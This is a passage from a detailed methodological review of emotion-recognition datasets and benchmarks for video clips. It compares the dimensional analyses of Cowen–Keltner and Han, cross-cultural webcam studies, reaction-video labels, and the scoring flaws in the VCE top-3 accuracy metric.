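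Two groups of listeners who heard the sounds differently could also produce this pattern, but their disagreement should make the scale ratings more spread out. The researchers controlled for this spread, and the relationship usually remained significant. This is decent evidence that individual listeners hear at least some of the in-between sounds as in between. The control is imperfect because mixing two groups changes the average and the spread at different rates, so a simple correction can fail to remove some of the effect. The public file of clip ratings contains only averages, so outsiders can't run the same test on the clips.

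### Looking for clusters in the original ratings

Bahar Azari and colleagues, including Barrett, returned to the question in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). They analysed the published ratings with methods that look for groups of clips and infer the number of groups from the data.

For the category ratings, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They treated each clip as a document and the ticked emotions as its words. A "topic" is then a set of probabilities over the 34 emotions, for example 50% fear, 30% horror and small amounts of the rest. The analyst fits the model with different numbers of topics and computes the perplexity of each fit, a measure of how badly it predicts the ratings. The natural choice is the number of topics with the lowest perplexity.

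There was no clear lowest point, so the 34 categories did not reduce to any smaller number of separable clusters. Azari and colleagues consider this inconsistent with Cowen and Keltner's count, but it seems to be only weak evidence against it. Cowen and Keltner had said that the clips form gradients, and a search for clusters in such data should find no obvious stopping point. The failure to compress 34 categories is also more consistent with 27 dimensions than with two or three.

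Principal component analysis of the same ratings produced less agreement on how many components to keep. Parallel analysis, a standard procedure that keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding component in random data, kept five. Other rules kept more, or all of them. Azari and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable to conclude that the ratings have no unambiguous structure.

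Parallel analysis can also give a large number of dimensions. Cowen applied it to people's judgments of how similar 600 emotion words are and got 49. Those judgments concern the meanings of words, not feelings about a clip, so the 49 does not contradict the 5, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the data analyzed.

Azari and colleagues also searched for clusters in the 14 affective scales, modelling the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds. This time, three clusters scored best on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. One cluster held clips that raters had mostly labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance or sexual desire. These six categories, of the nine with enough clips to include, are all more or less pleasant.

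The 14 scales do help tell these emotions apart. The neural network described earlier used them to predict a clip's top category far better than chance, even though there are no gaps between the clouds. Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for such mismatches but say their results don't show which is right. The everyday categories may be real but hard to detect in these measurements, or they may be loose names for very varied experiences.

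### New ratings on 28 scales

Han and colleagues collected new ratings, which makes their study a more independent test. They chose 998 clips from the collection that were as different from one another as possible. According to *Dimensional space of human emotions*, a summary on Han's website, they started with 70 terms from the literature, removed those that described the situation rather than the feeling, merged synonyms and opposites, and ended with 28 rating scales.

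Some of these scales name emotions, such as fear, anger and happiness. Others are broader, such as valence, safety and fairness, and a few come from biology, such as how persistent a feeling is. The researchers checked that the 28 terms varied in meaning, so that if they found only a few dimensions, it would not be because the questionnaire was repetitive. They then dropped five scales because the answers were unreliable.

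The researchers had trouble deciding how many factors to keep. Six common statistical criteria suggested one, four or six for the clips. They put more weight on cross-validation, in which they ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of the data and tested the resulting model on the other half. Two to four factors looked reasonable by this test. When they removed some of the scales at random and repeated the analysis, the fourth factor, which they called safety, proved unstable, so they settled on three.

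The first factor was valence, which accounted for 41% of the common variance, and the second was arousal, with 24%. The third, with 15%, was new. They named it generalizability, meaning roughly whether a feeling belongs to one specific kind of situation or could arise in many. Together the three account for 81% (the separate figures are rounded), and a fourth would have raised this only to 83%. Short written stories produced much the same three factors.

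Common variance is the variation that a scale shares with the other scales. If people reliably agree about which clips are physically disgusting, and part of that agreement is unrelated to any other scale, factor analysis treats that part as unique to the disgust scale and excludes it from the common variance. So 81% of the common variance may be much less than 81% of what viewers reliably report. Cowen and Keltner raised this objection earlier about lone labels, and it applies to Han and colleagues' main result.

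The researchers checked whether their result depended on the technique. They tried principal component analysis, a neural network that compresses the ratings, and principal preserved component analysis, the method Cowen had developed for the music study. All three gave a small number of dimensions when judged by cumulative variance explained. Since Cowen's own method gave few dimensions under this rule, most of the gap between 3 and 27 probably comes from the stopping rule and the choice of questions rather than from the algorithm.

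The clips may also make emotional life look simpler than it is. When Han and colleagues asked people about more than 10,000 everyday experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic, four factors explained only 54% of the common variance. Han and colleagues describe the clips as relatively stereotypical examples, because Cowen and Keltner had searched for them with particular emotions in mind. Such clear cases probably line up more neatly along valence and arousal than everyday experiences do. The comparison is rough, however, because the daily-life questionnaire was not identical to the one used for the clips.

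The two teams hardly disagree about clusters. Han and colleagues found that the distances between all pairs of experiences did not show the separate peaks that distinct groups would create. K-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, produced groups that matched the intended categories poorly. Even with only the best examples of the basic emotions, a clustering analysis failed to recover anger, fear and the others as separate groups. Han and colleagues take this as evidence against theories of discrete emotions. Cowen and Keltner had also written that reported experience is not simply clustered.

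### Variance explained and reliable differences

In a 2025 review, Lin and colleagues, including Han and Adolphs, use the two studies to show how methods shape conclusions. One team analysed yes-or-no category choices and kept every statistically reliable dimension, while the other analysed continuous ratings and kept the dimensions that accounted for most of the variance. A dimension can be statistically reliable even if the additional variance it explains is "miniscule". Lin and colleagues consider both approaches defensible.

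The same applies to the three-label example above, where the contrast between fear and horror makes up 8% of the real variation. A short description of how the clips differ can omit that contrast, but anyone studying whether viewers distinguish fear from horror needs it.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that the three dimensions describe people's experience, while the 27 categories describe reliable distinctions between people's concepts of emotions. This is less convincing, because both sets of participants watched the clips and reported how they felt using words that experimenters had chosen. Ticking a box marked "nostalgia" may well draw more on concepts than rating a feeling from unpleasant to pleasant, but neither study measured the difference.

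### Scoring confusions between near neighbours

The replication test is the more useful guide to which labels a benchmark should score. If a distinction doesn't recur between two groups of people, no model can learn it, so there is no reason to reward a model that appears to. A score averaged over all 34 categories gives about a fifth of its weight to the seven labels without a dimension of their own. Some of these labels may still be informative because they overlap with others. For example, Cowen mentions blends of sympathy and empathic pain, so a designer could merge those two labels and lose little information.

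Fear and horror remain separate categories among the 27. A model that uses the two words at random therefore misses a distinction that viewers reliably report, and it should lose points for this over the whole collection. On a single clip, however, a panel of twelve can easily put two close categories in the wrong order, so "horror" is a perfectly good answer where fear narrowly won.

The usual scoring rule handles similar emotions badly because it counts only the top label. Suppose each viewer has one vote and a clip gets 50% fear, 40% horror and 10% surprise. Model A predicts 40% fear, 50% horror and 10% surprise. Model B predicts 50% fear, 30% horror, 10% surprise and 10% amusement. Model A is scored as wrong and Model B as right, even though A only shifts a tenth of the votes between two similar emotions, while B shifts a tenth from horror to amusement.

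A scoring rule could instead weight each misplaced vote by how far apart the two emotions are. If confusing fear with horror has a weight of 0.2 and confusing horror with amusement has a weight of 1, A's penalty is 0.02 and B's is 0.10. The weights should come from the human ratings, for instance from how strongly the shares for two emotions correlate across clips once the noise is removed. Valence and arousal alone would be a poor basis for the weights because fear and anger are close together on those scales, so a model would receive only a small penalty for predicting anger for a clip that frightens everyone.

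A lenient penalty, however, could hide a model's failure to learn the difference between fear and horror, so it would be better to score that contrast separately. This can be done by subtracting the panel's horror share from its fear share for every clip, doing the same with the model's predictions, and correlating the two sets of differences. The correlation will look low even for an excellent model, because the difference between two similar labels is mostly noise in a panel of twelve. Dividing it by the noise ceiling, which the previous section calculated for the amusement label, corrects for this. In the three-label example, the ceiling is 0.88 for fear plus horror and only 0.58 for fear minus horror. A model with raw correlations of 0.53 for the sum and 0.35 for the difference therefore reaches about 0.6 of the ceiling on both.

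Han and colleagues' result suggests one more check, which is to predict the category ratings from valence and arousal alone and see how much the model adds. If valence and arousal account for most of the shared variation in ratings of these clips, a model that captures only how pleasant and how exciting a clip is may do well on any overall measure of similarity, and its score can be mistaken for evidence that it recognizes 27 emotions. Fear and horror are both unpleasant and agitating, so most of a model's ability to distinguish them would have to show up in what it adds beyond valence and arousal.

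## Viewers' faces as labels, and the same clips in other countries

The standard ratings of the 2,185 clips record what Americans wrote or ticked on a form. A developer testing a model for use in Osaka needs to know whether people there react to them the same way. Filming viewers' faces with a webcam while the clips play would also be more convenient than using a form, because viewers wouldn't have to answer anything.

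For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues showed the clips to people mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, asked them what they felt, and collected 45,231 webcam recordings of their reactions. Cowen and some of his co-authors worked at Hume AI, a company he founded to build AI that responds to emotional expression, and others worked at Google. Hume AI presents the study as company research in *Publication in Frontiers in Psychology*. The researchers therefore had a commercial interest in finding that faces reveal a lot, although some of their results suggest otherwise.

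### Reports in English and Japanese

The study had 1,332 participants who answered in English and only 61 who answered in Japanese. The English-language group included 568 people from the United States, 158 from the United Kingdom, 96 from Portugal and 94 from Poland, so many answered in a foreign language. English-language participants responded to about 31 clips on average, and Japanese participants to 274. About 19 English-language participants and 8 Japanese ones responded to each clip. One Japanese participant with unusual tastes or habits could therefore affect the results for an eighth of the clips.

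Most participants chose from Cowen and Keltner's 34 emotion categories and scored each choice from 1 to 100. Bilingual researchers translated the form. Some terms have no exact counterpart. For example, "aesthetic appreciation" became 美的感動, which is closer to "being moved by beauty". Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could miss such differences in usage.

To compare the two languages, they drew one English-language rating and one Japanese rating of each clip at random and correlated them across the clips. They then divided the result by the agreement to be expected within each group:

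adjusted *r* = *r*(English, Japanese) / √(*r*(English, English) × *r*(Japanese, Japanese)).

Suppose the ratings of one emotion correlate at 0.36 among English-language raters, 0.25 among Japanese raters and 0.27 between the two groups. The adjusted correlation is 0.27 / √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.90. A high adjusted correlation means that two raters from different groups disagree only slightly more than two from the same group. Any two raters can still disagree a great deal about a clip.

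The adjusted correlation was 0.92 for amusement and 0.89 for joy, and it exceeded 0.9 for several other emotions, including fear, interest and sadness. A separate set of participants rated valence and arousal, for which the adjusted correlations were 0.74 and −0.065. Cowen and colleagues take this difference as evidence that people in different cultures share specific emotions more than they share broad evaluations.

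The near-zero correlation between the two countries' arousal ratings is hard to accept at face value, because clips of near misses and waterfalls ought to differ in how much they agitate people in either country. The study had 1,797 Japanese ratings of valence and arousal for 2,185 clips, fewer than one per clip, compared with 14,856 Japanese responses on the categories. But the reported standard error is small (0.06), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The two groups may have understood the arousal question differently.

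The researchers also counted the dimensions that the two languages share, using the method Cowen had developed for his music study, and found at least 21. Fear and horror, which were separate among the original 27, formed a single dimension. Triumph gained its own dimension, and awe and nostalgia lost theirs. The merger of fear and horror weakens the case for penalizing a model that confuses them when the intended audience isn't American. It doesn't prove that Japanese viewers treat the two as the same, because a study with eight Japanese participants per clip could easily miss a real distinction.

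### Age, gender and local content

Viewers within one country also differ. Duan, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A standardized database of Chinese emotional short videos* with 240 Chinese videos, which averaged two and a half minutes, much longer than the clips in the Cowen and Keltner collection. Assistants had picked each video to evoke one of seven emotions or a neutral state, and four psychologists had to agree on each choice. The 360 participants were 60 men and 60 women from each of three age groups (20–24, 25–29 and 30–34). Each person rated 40 videos for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 9, so each video had 60 raters, with ten men and ten women from each age group.

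| Videos and scale | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust, valence | 2.59 | 1.98 |
| Fear, valence | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Tenderness, arousal | 6.13 | 6.80 |
| All videos, arousal | 5.62 | 5.86 |

Women found the disgusting videos more unpleasant than men did, but found the frightening ones slightly less unpleasant. This doesn't fit well with Duan and colleagues' summary that women always tend to report stronger emotional responses. Age had no consistent effect either. The average valence of the frightening videos was 2.16 in the youngest group, 2.71 in the middle group and 2.27 in the oldest.

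These differences are small beside the differences between kinds of video. Duan and colleagues measured effects with partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with that variation plus the unexplained remainder. For valence it was 0.86 for the kind of video, 0.04 for the way gender changed the response to each kind, and 0.03 for the way age did. (For arousal the article prints 0.10 for age, but its own test statistic implies 0.01.)

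A moderate change in the panel's makeup therefore has little effect on a single average label. If a panel has 60% women instead of 40%, the expected valence of a disgusting video falls by 0.2 × 0.61, or about 0.12 points on the nine-point scale. That is less than the chance variation between panels of nine people.

However, averages over a whole category can hide disagreement about particular videos. If men prefer half of the funny videos and women prefer the other half, the category averages will be equal. The second experiment suggests that this happens. For each of the six groups, Duan and colleagues selected the nine videos that had most clearly produced a positive, neutral or negative state. They then showed 20 new men and 20 new women aged 20–24 the videos for their own gender, the videos for the other gender, and nine film clips. The top three for each state and gender made 18 places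 in total, and 16 of them went to videos selected for the viewer's own gender, compared with about six expected by chance.

Participants also tended to like the videos for their own group more and to find them more familiar, which may explain part of the advantage. A label can be accurate for the average viewer but still poorly predict which clip will amuse a particular viewer. Duan and colleagues tested only people aged 20 to 34 and used a personality questionnaire to favour outgoing, emotionally stable volunteers, so the general public would probably vary more.

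The setting of a video also matters. In *Comparison of response to Chinese and Western videos of mental-health-related emotions*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) analysed ratings from 333 Chinese participants who watched Chinese videos and four Western film excerpts. All four Western excerpts evoked their target emotion more strongly than any other emotion. But the Western comedy averaged 2.74 out of 5 for happiness, compared with 3.36 to 3.74 for the three Chinese ones, and the Chinese sad videos also evoked more sadness than the Western one. Results for anger and fear were mixed.

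Wang and colleagues conclude that local content is generally more effective. They used only one subtitled Western excerpt per emotion, so they can't separate the effect of culture from that of the excerpt's quality, and a comedy probably loses more in subtitles than a horror film does. Their results and the Japanese ones both suggest that the kind of emotion a video evokes varies less between countries than its strength does. A benchmark that scores intensity therefore needs local raters more than one that scores categories does.

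### Predicting reports from faces

Cowen and colleagues used the webcam recordings to measure how much of viewers' verbal reports they could predict from their faces. Two American raters watched each two-second segment without knowing which clip the viewer was watching, and chose from 42 emotions that the viewer might be feeling. A neural network also scored the faces for 30 expressions. It was trained on faces in YouTube videos that English speakers in India had labelled. Averages and peaks of these scores gave 102 numbers per recording.

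The researchers then fitted a linear model that used these numbers to predict the average report for a clip along the 21 shared dimensions. They tested it on clips left out of the fitting. Predictions from a single person's recording correlated with the average report at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. For predictions from the average face of a very large audience, the estimated correlations were 0.70 and 0.80.

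The last two figures are extrapolations. They describe what the model would achieve if the noise from individual viewers averaged out completely. According to the article, one American recording captures 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression, and one Japanese recording 3.1%. If one recording captures a fraction *s*, the average of *N* recordings captures

*Ns* / (1 − *s* + *Ns*).

The study had about 5.6 Japanese recordings per clip, which by this formula capture 15% of the variation. The expected correlation from those faces is 0.80 × √0.15, or about 0.31. Capturing 80% of the variation would take about 24 American or 125 Japanese viewers per clip. These figures are much less encouraging than 0.80 for anyone who wants to label clips by filming viewers, and asking a dozen people what they felt costs less.

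Some of the difficulty with Japanese faces may come from the people and software reading them, since no Japanese raters coded the faces. Cowen and colleagues also found that expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. A model fitted to American faces had a correlation of only 0.01 when applied to Japanese ones. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers standardized each facial measure within each country, so that a slight smile counted for more in countries where people smile less strongly.

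This is decent evidence that similar facial movements go with similar reports in both countries. But the correction requires many recordings from each country, so software can't apply it to a single new viewer whose usual expressiveness is unknown.

Viewers' faces distinguished at least 12 of the 21 dimensions, but they did not separate fear from anxiety, joy from relief, or sadness from anger. The failure to separate sadness from anger is surprising, and it would be a serious flaw in a label for a film about injustice.

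### The instruction to react expressively

Participants knew that the camera was on. In a box at the top of the screen, the researchers told them to use their faces expressively and to "react in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings." The researchers had added this after people in pilot versions reported holding back their reactions.

The reason is understandable, because a webcam study of viewers who suppress their expressions measures little besides their restraint. But the instruction also makes expressions deliberate. A participant who knows that a rotting carcass is supposed to be disgusting can wrinkle her nose as asked, and then tick "disgust". Her face and her report will match even if she feels very little. This resembles the earlier problem of people answering from general knowledge instead of feeling, but here it can affect both the face and the report.

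The instruction probably strengthened the link between faces and reports, so the correlations are likely higher than they would be for people who watch without being told to perform. It also complicates the comparison between countries. Japanese participants may have been less expressive because they are less expressive in daily life, or because they were less willing to act for a camera. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have made the faces they thought they should make, and say that the study could not test whether the naturalness of expressions differed between cultures. Giving the instruction to a random half of participants would have measured its effect.

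It does strengthen the evidence that a single viewer's face only weakly indicates how the audience as a whole responded, since this was true even of people who were trying to make their feelings clear.

### Hume-Reaction and the 2022 MuSe challenge

Hume AI supplied a similar set of recordings, called Hume-Reaction, to MuSe, a competition for emotion-recognition software. *The MuSe 2022 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (Christ, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, which contains more than 70 hours of video of 1,138 people in the United States and 1,084 in South Africa, who filmed themselves at home. Cowen and two of his co-authors on the paper were at Hume AI.

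The paper gives the number of stimuli as 2,185, which suggests they came from the Cowen and Keltner collection. Hume AI's competition page gives 1,841. That is the number of pieces in Cowen's music study, so the page may give the wrong study's figure.

Unlike in most tasks in this field, the software receives only the viewer's face and voice, not the clip, and has to predict that viewer's own report. Participants had chosen from 48 emotions and scored their strength, and the organizers kept seven: adoration, amusement, anxiety, disgust, empathic pain, fear and surprise. They rescaled the scores for each recording to a scale of 0 to 1. If they stretched every recording's scores to fill that range, faint and intense amusement could end up with the same label.

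No person appears in both the training and the test recordings, so software can't score well by memorizing individuals. The organizers do not say whether they also separated the clips. If the same clips appear in both sets, software could learn the typical reports for each clip, provided something in the recording, such as its length, revealed which clip was playing.

Scores are correlations averaged over the seven emotions. On the test set, the organizers' baseline scored 0.28 and the winning entry, described in *Hybrid Multimodal Feature Extraction, Mining and Fusion for Sentiment Analysis* (Jia Li and colleagues, 2022), scored 0.39. A rival competition, ABAW, reused the data in 2023. *Computer Vision Estimation of Emotion Reaction Intensity in the Wild* (Qian, Kargarandehkordi and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.31 on the test set from video alone. *Emotional Reaction Intensity Estimation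 Based on Multimodal Data* (2023) reports 0.40, but on the validation set, which developers can use while tuning their systems.

In *Multimodal Feature Extraction and Fusion for Emotional Reaction Intensity Estimation* (2023), facial features predicted viewers' reactions better than audio features, scoring 0.39 on the validation set compared with 0.23. The organizers detected vocalizations in only 8,064 recordings, about a third of the 25,067 reported in *Integrating Holistic and Local Information to Estimate Emotional Reaction Intensity* (2023).

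These systems are several years old. A current model might do better, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible. Researchers can estimate the noise in a clip's average rating by comparing raters, but each recording here has only one person's report, and that person can't watch the clip for the first time again. Asking human observers to guess the reports from the same recordings would at least provide a human baseline.

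Later ABAW rounds used another Hume AI dataset, in which people imitate the emotion of someone in a "seed" video and then rate the emotions in that video (*Affective Behaviour Analysis via Integrating Multi-Modal Knowledge*, 2024). The 2026 round still used this dataset, and *Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026) gives validation baselines of 0.09 for faces and 0.24 for audio. Neither figure is evidence about evoked emotion, because the people were imitating the videos rather than reacting to them.

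### Labels from reaction videos

Google's Evoked Expressions from Videos dataset (*EEV*, 2020) uses viewers' facial expressions as labels instead of self-reports. Researchers searched online for "reaction videos", in which people film themselves watching something else. They found the original video through the description and matched the two frame by frame. A recognition model then scored the viewer's face six times a second for 15 expressions, and these scores became the original video's labels. The dataset contains 36.7 million sets of scores for 23,574 videos, which total about 1,700 hours.

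The 15 expressions are amusement, anger, awe, concentration, confusion, contempt, contentment, disappointment, doubt, elation, interest, pain, sadness, surprise and triumph. Fear and disgust are missing because the researchers kept only expressions that their model recognized well, so horror videos rank highest for concentration, contempt, doubt and surprise. Practical jokes rank highest for elation, but also for sadness, perhaps because the model mistakes some laughing faces for crying ones.

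When the researchers checked the recognition model against human judgments of faces, it agreed with the average judgment better than a single human rater did. The comparison favors the model, because a model trained on many people's answers learns what they have in common, while each rater adds personal quirks. More importantly, the raters judged what the faces appeared to show, and nobody asked the people in the reaction videos what they felt.

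A test on these labels is therefore partly circular. Suppose the recognition model's amusement scores correlate at 0.6 with viewers' actual amusement. A system that reproduces those scores exactly, errors included, will get 1.0 on the benchmark, though its scores correlate with viewers' actual amusement at only 0.6. A system that measured viewers' actual amusement perfectly would get only 0.6. Adding more videos doesn't help, since the recognition model repeats its mistakes on all of them.

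The 2024 study does not provide an independent check on these labels either. The two expression networks have almost the same design, including the size of their memory layers, and both learned from observers' labels of faces in online videos. If both classify a frown of concentration as contempt, their agreement will make the error look like a finding.

A further problem is that people who post reaction videos want an audience, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. They often choose something they expect to react to, and they may talk throughout, which moves the mouth and brows regardless of what they feel. Some of their enthusiasm is probably genuine, but it's impossible to tell how much from the face alone.

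*EEV* does include one test against people's own answers. The researchers trained a model on their labels and then retrained it on films from LIRIS-ACCEDE, for which viewers had reported valence and arousal over time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with reported valence and 0.24 with reported arousal, compared with 0.22 on both for a model trained on the films alone. The face labels therefore seem to contain some information about feelings, but the gain is small. The experiment also had no comparison model first trained on the same videos for an unrelated task, so part of the gain may come from training on more video.

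The baseline model predicted the dataset's own labels from the images, faces and sound in the original videos, with an average correlation of 0.139. Removing the faces did not change the score, so a viewer's expression evidently depends on much more than the expressions of the people on screen.

*ReactioNet* (Li, 2023) presents a larger collection, with 1.1 million stimulus-reaction pairs, and describes the facial behaviour as spontaneous. Its method uses the stimulus to help detect facial movements. This may improve detection, but it makes the output less suitable as a label for the stimulus, because the software can partly infer a viewer's smile from the joke being shown.

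### What a face adds to a report

A face can show how one viewer's response differs from the rest. Cowen and colleagues compared how well they could predict a person's reports from that person's own face, from the faces of others in the same country, and from faces in the other country. About 70% of what a person's own face explained was specific to that person. For the part shared with viewers in the other country, the article gives both 24% and 19%. If most people laugh at a clip and one viewer winces, that viewer's face may show that the clip's average label is wrong for them.

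The 70% is a share of what faces explain, and faces may explain little of the variation in people's reports. The winning score of 0.39 on Hume-Reaction corresponds to about 15% of that variation. Some of the link between faces and reports may also reflect personal style, since a person who grimaces at everything may give everything high scores.

Facial expressions can't replace viewers' own reports as the standard for evoked emotion. Researchers know which expressions go with relief or empathic pain only because they asked people what they felt, or asked observers to guess. The 2024 study found no facial difference between several pairs of emotions that viewers reliably separate in words, and someone with a still face may be calm, bored or absorbed. Viewers' reports contain errors too, but if a benchmark uses only faces, researchers can't tell when the software has misread them.

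Viewers' reports and webcam recordings work better together, because the reports name the emotions and the recordings help to place them in time. A viewer who ticks both "fear" and "relief" for the sledding clip doesn't record when each feeling came, but a webcam may show a tense face as the car approaches and a relaxed one after it misses.

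## Video Cognitive Empathy and Video to Valence

Viewers' facial expressions proved a poor substitute for asking them what they felt, and a few thousand rated clips are not enough to train a modern video model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore paid people to fill in forms about 61,046 clips, 28 times as many as Cowen and Keltner used. They published two datasets in 2022. Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE) records which emotions each clip evokes, and Video to Valence (V2V) records which of two clips is more pleasant to watch.

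Mazeika and colleagues wanted to improve recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a platform. Platforms usually optimize these systems for engagement or watch time, which are easy to measure. But a clip that makes people angry or envious can hold their attention and still be bad for them. If a model could predict from a video how people will feel, a platform could choose videos for viewers' wellbeing. In their supplement, Mazeika and colleagues distinguish what people want, what they do, and what happens to them as a result, and argue that what people do is a poor guide to what happens to them. They also present the datasets as AI safety research, because a powerful future system that maximized a bad stand-in for human values, such as watch time, could do great damage.

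### Sixty-one thousand silent clips

Student members of the team took the clips from Reddit and Instagram pages that seemed likely to evoke emotions. The Reddit pages included "IdiotsInCars", "oddlysatisfying" and "MadeMeCry", and the Instagram hashtags included "closecall" and "proposalvideo". The clips last 14.1 seconds on average and 239 hours in total. The researchers removed the sound so that the emotions would depend on the events shown and not on a soundtrack. They used a nudity detector and then looked at thumbnails to filter out inappropriate clips. The dataset has 50,000 clips for training and 11,046 for testing.

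About 400 workers, most of them in the United States, rated the clips on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They first had to pass a test. In one question, they had to choose which emotion a person may experience on seeing someone stub a toe, and the options were empathic pain (the right answer), awe, excitement and calmness. Between 12 and 15 workers rated each clip, 13 on average. They chose from the 27 emotions that Cowen and Keltner had found to be distinct, each shown with a short definition, and scored the strength of each emotion they chose on a scale from 1 to 10. They could also mark a clip as impossible to judge without sound.

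Each task contained 15 clips and paid 35 cents. The clips run for about three and a half minutes in total, so even a worker who answered instantly would have earned about $6 an hour, which gave workers a reason to hurry. Thirteen ratings for each of 61,046 clips make nearly 800,000 ratings, or about 2,000 per worker. If the same workers rated both the training and the test clips, a model can learn their rating habits and score higher on the test by matching them.

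Two details of the form affect the labels. The strength slider started at 10, so a worker who didn't touch it recorded the strongest possible feeling. And because "most internet videos are somewhat amusing", anyone who chose amusement also had to choose a second emotion. A viewer who finds a clip only funny therefore has to invent another feeling, and these filler answers end up among the weaker emotions on the clip's list. The rule does make sense if the aim is to keep one label from dominating the others.

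### Three right answers

The official score for VCE is top-3 accuracy. In image recognition this term usually means that a model gets three guesses at one right answer. Here the model gets one guess and there are three right answers:

top-3 accuracy = (test clips where the model's first choice is among the panel's three strongest emotions) / (all test clips).

For one of the paper's example clips, eleven of the fourteen raters (79%) chose amusement, three (21%) chose surprise, two each (14%) chose awkwardness and romance, and one (7%) chose empathic pain. "Amusement" and "surprise" count as equally correct answers from a model, although only three raters chose surprise. Awkwardness and romance are tied on votes for third place, so the strength scores decide which one takes it. If the slider was left at 10 for all four of those votes, the tie is exact and the winner depends on how the software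 sorts equal numbers.

The rule about amusement probably contributed to this. If the form enforced it, all fourteen raters chose at least one emotion other than amusement. The four other emotions listed account for only eight votes, so at least six more votes went to emotions too rare to list. A single rater's filler answer could have decided which emotion ranked third.

The other two example clips have similar ties. In one, admiration, adoration and interest tie for second place at 23%, so one of the three has to be counted as wrong. In the other, aesthetic appreciation and surprise tie for third.

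Strength scores don't help much when the panel is small. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Emodiversity*, the guide to their data files, print the full label of one clip. Each emotion has an average strength between 0 and 1, with zero for raters who did not choose it. The values fit twelve raters who could each give up to 10 points:

| Emotion | Average strength | Points out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
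| Admiration | 0.442 | 53 |
| Adoration | 0.233 | 28 |
| Awe | 0.225 | 27 |
| Surprise | 0.208 | 25 |
| Satisfaction | 0.142 | 17 |

A model must answer "awe" to be scored as correct, but the correct answer would have been "surprise" if a single rater had set the surprise slider three points higher.

Even a model that knew how all viewers would respond to a clip could not always pick an emotion in a panel's top three. It would nearly always be right on the clip with 79% amusement, because almost any new panel would put amusement in its top three. But if five emotions were equally common among all viewers and the rest were rare, chance would determine which three ranked highest in a panel of thirteen, and the model would be right only 60% of the time. The highest achievable score therefore depends on how many clips of each kind there are. Mazeika and colleagues list no human score next to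 their models, and the label files contain only averages, so nobody can split the panels in half to estimate one. It is therefore unclear how close a score of 74% is to the ceiling.

### Amusement and the other 26 emotions

A program that picks one of the 27 emotions at random will name one of a clip's three strongest emotions 3 times in 27, or 11.1% of the time. This score is very easy to beat because some emotions are much more common than others. Always answering "amusement" scores 35.7%, which is about 3,940 of the 11,046 test clips. Always answering "surprise" would apparently score about 23%, since *StimuVAR* counts 2,529 test clips labelled with it. If so, the other 25 emotions average less than 10% each.

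The imbalance comes partly from the sources of the clips. Mazeika and colleagues report that amusement is the most common emotion for clips from the Reddit page "funny", and admiration for clips from "fastworkers". A model can therefore score fairly well by recognizing what kind of page a clip belongs on. A baseline given only the name of the page would measure how well this works.

A single average can also hide a large weakness. *StimuVAR* reports separate results for the surprise clips, which make up nearly a quarter of the data. VideoChat2, a 2024 video language model that the researchers had trained further on VCE, scored 40.1% on the whole test set but only 14.8% on those clips. A balanced score, which averages the 27 per-emotion accuracies, would expose this. Accuracy would be noisy for rare emotions, but with 11,046 test clips, most of them should have enough examples.

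### Scoring all 27 numbers

Mazeika and colleagues trained their models on the full distribution of responses, with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute differences between the model's 27 numbers and the panel's. Top-3 accuracy uses little of that distribution. The table applies both measures to three invented predictions for the clip with 79% amusement, using selection shares and counting unlisted emotions as zero.

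| Prediction | Top-3 result | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement 70%, surprise 20%, awkwardness, romance and empathic pain 10% each | Right | 21 |
| Surprise 80%, amusement 20% | Right | 153 |
| Joy 50%, amusement 45%, surprise 20%, awkwardness and romance 14% each, empathic pain 7% | Wrong | 85 |

The second prediction gets full marks even though it labels a laughing audience as astonished. The third is roughly right, except that it counts some of the amusement as joy.

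Total error also has a weakness, which affects both training and scoring. The median minimizes absolute error, and for most emotions on most clips the median is zero. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a group of clips, of which 40% have a fear score of 0.5 and the rest have a score of 0. The average is 0.2, but predicting 0 gives a smaller expected error (0.20) than predicting 0.2 (0.24). A model trained to minimize absolute error therefore learns to predict zero for emotions that are possible but unlikely. Squared error doesn't have this problem because its best prediction is the average.

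Another option is cross-entropy, which treats the responses as probabilities and penalizes the model more the less probability it assigned to each one. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but with a panel of thirteen it also penalizes a model for failing to predict one person's accidental click. Correlating the predicted and actual scores for each emotion across all clips is probably the most informative single addition, because it gives no credit for predicting that amusement is common, only for predicting which clips are more amusing than others.

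### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The first models tested on VCE are now mostly of historical interest. Mazeika and colleagues retrained VideoMAE, STAM and R(2+1)D, networks built to recognize actions in video, to predict emotions. They also tested CLIP, which matches images with text, without training it on VCE. They used it to select the best fit for each video from 27 sentences of the form "The video most strongly evokes..." Later results come from *StimuVAR*, which introduces a model of the same name that combines a visual network with a language model.

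| Method | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11.1% |
| CLIP | 28.4% |
| Always "amusement" | 35.7% |
| Chat-UniVi (2024), no training on VCE | 38.6% |
| R(2+1)D | 65.6% |
| STAM | 66.4% |
| VideoMAE | 68.9% |
| MM-VEMA (2023) | 73.3% |
| StimuVAR | 73.5% |

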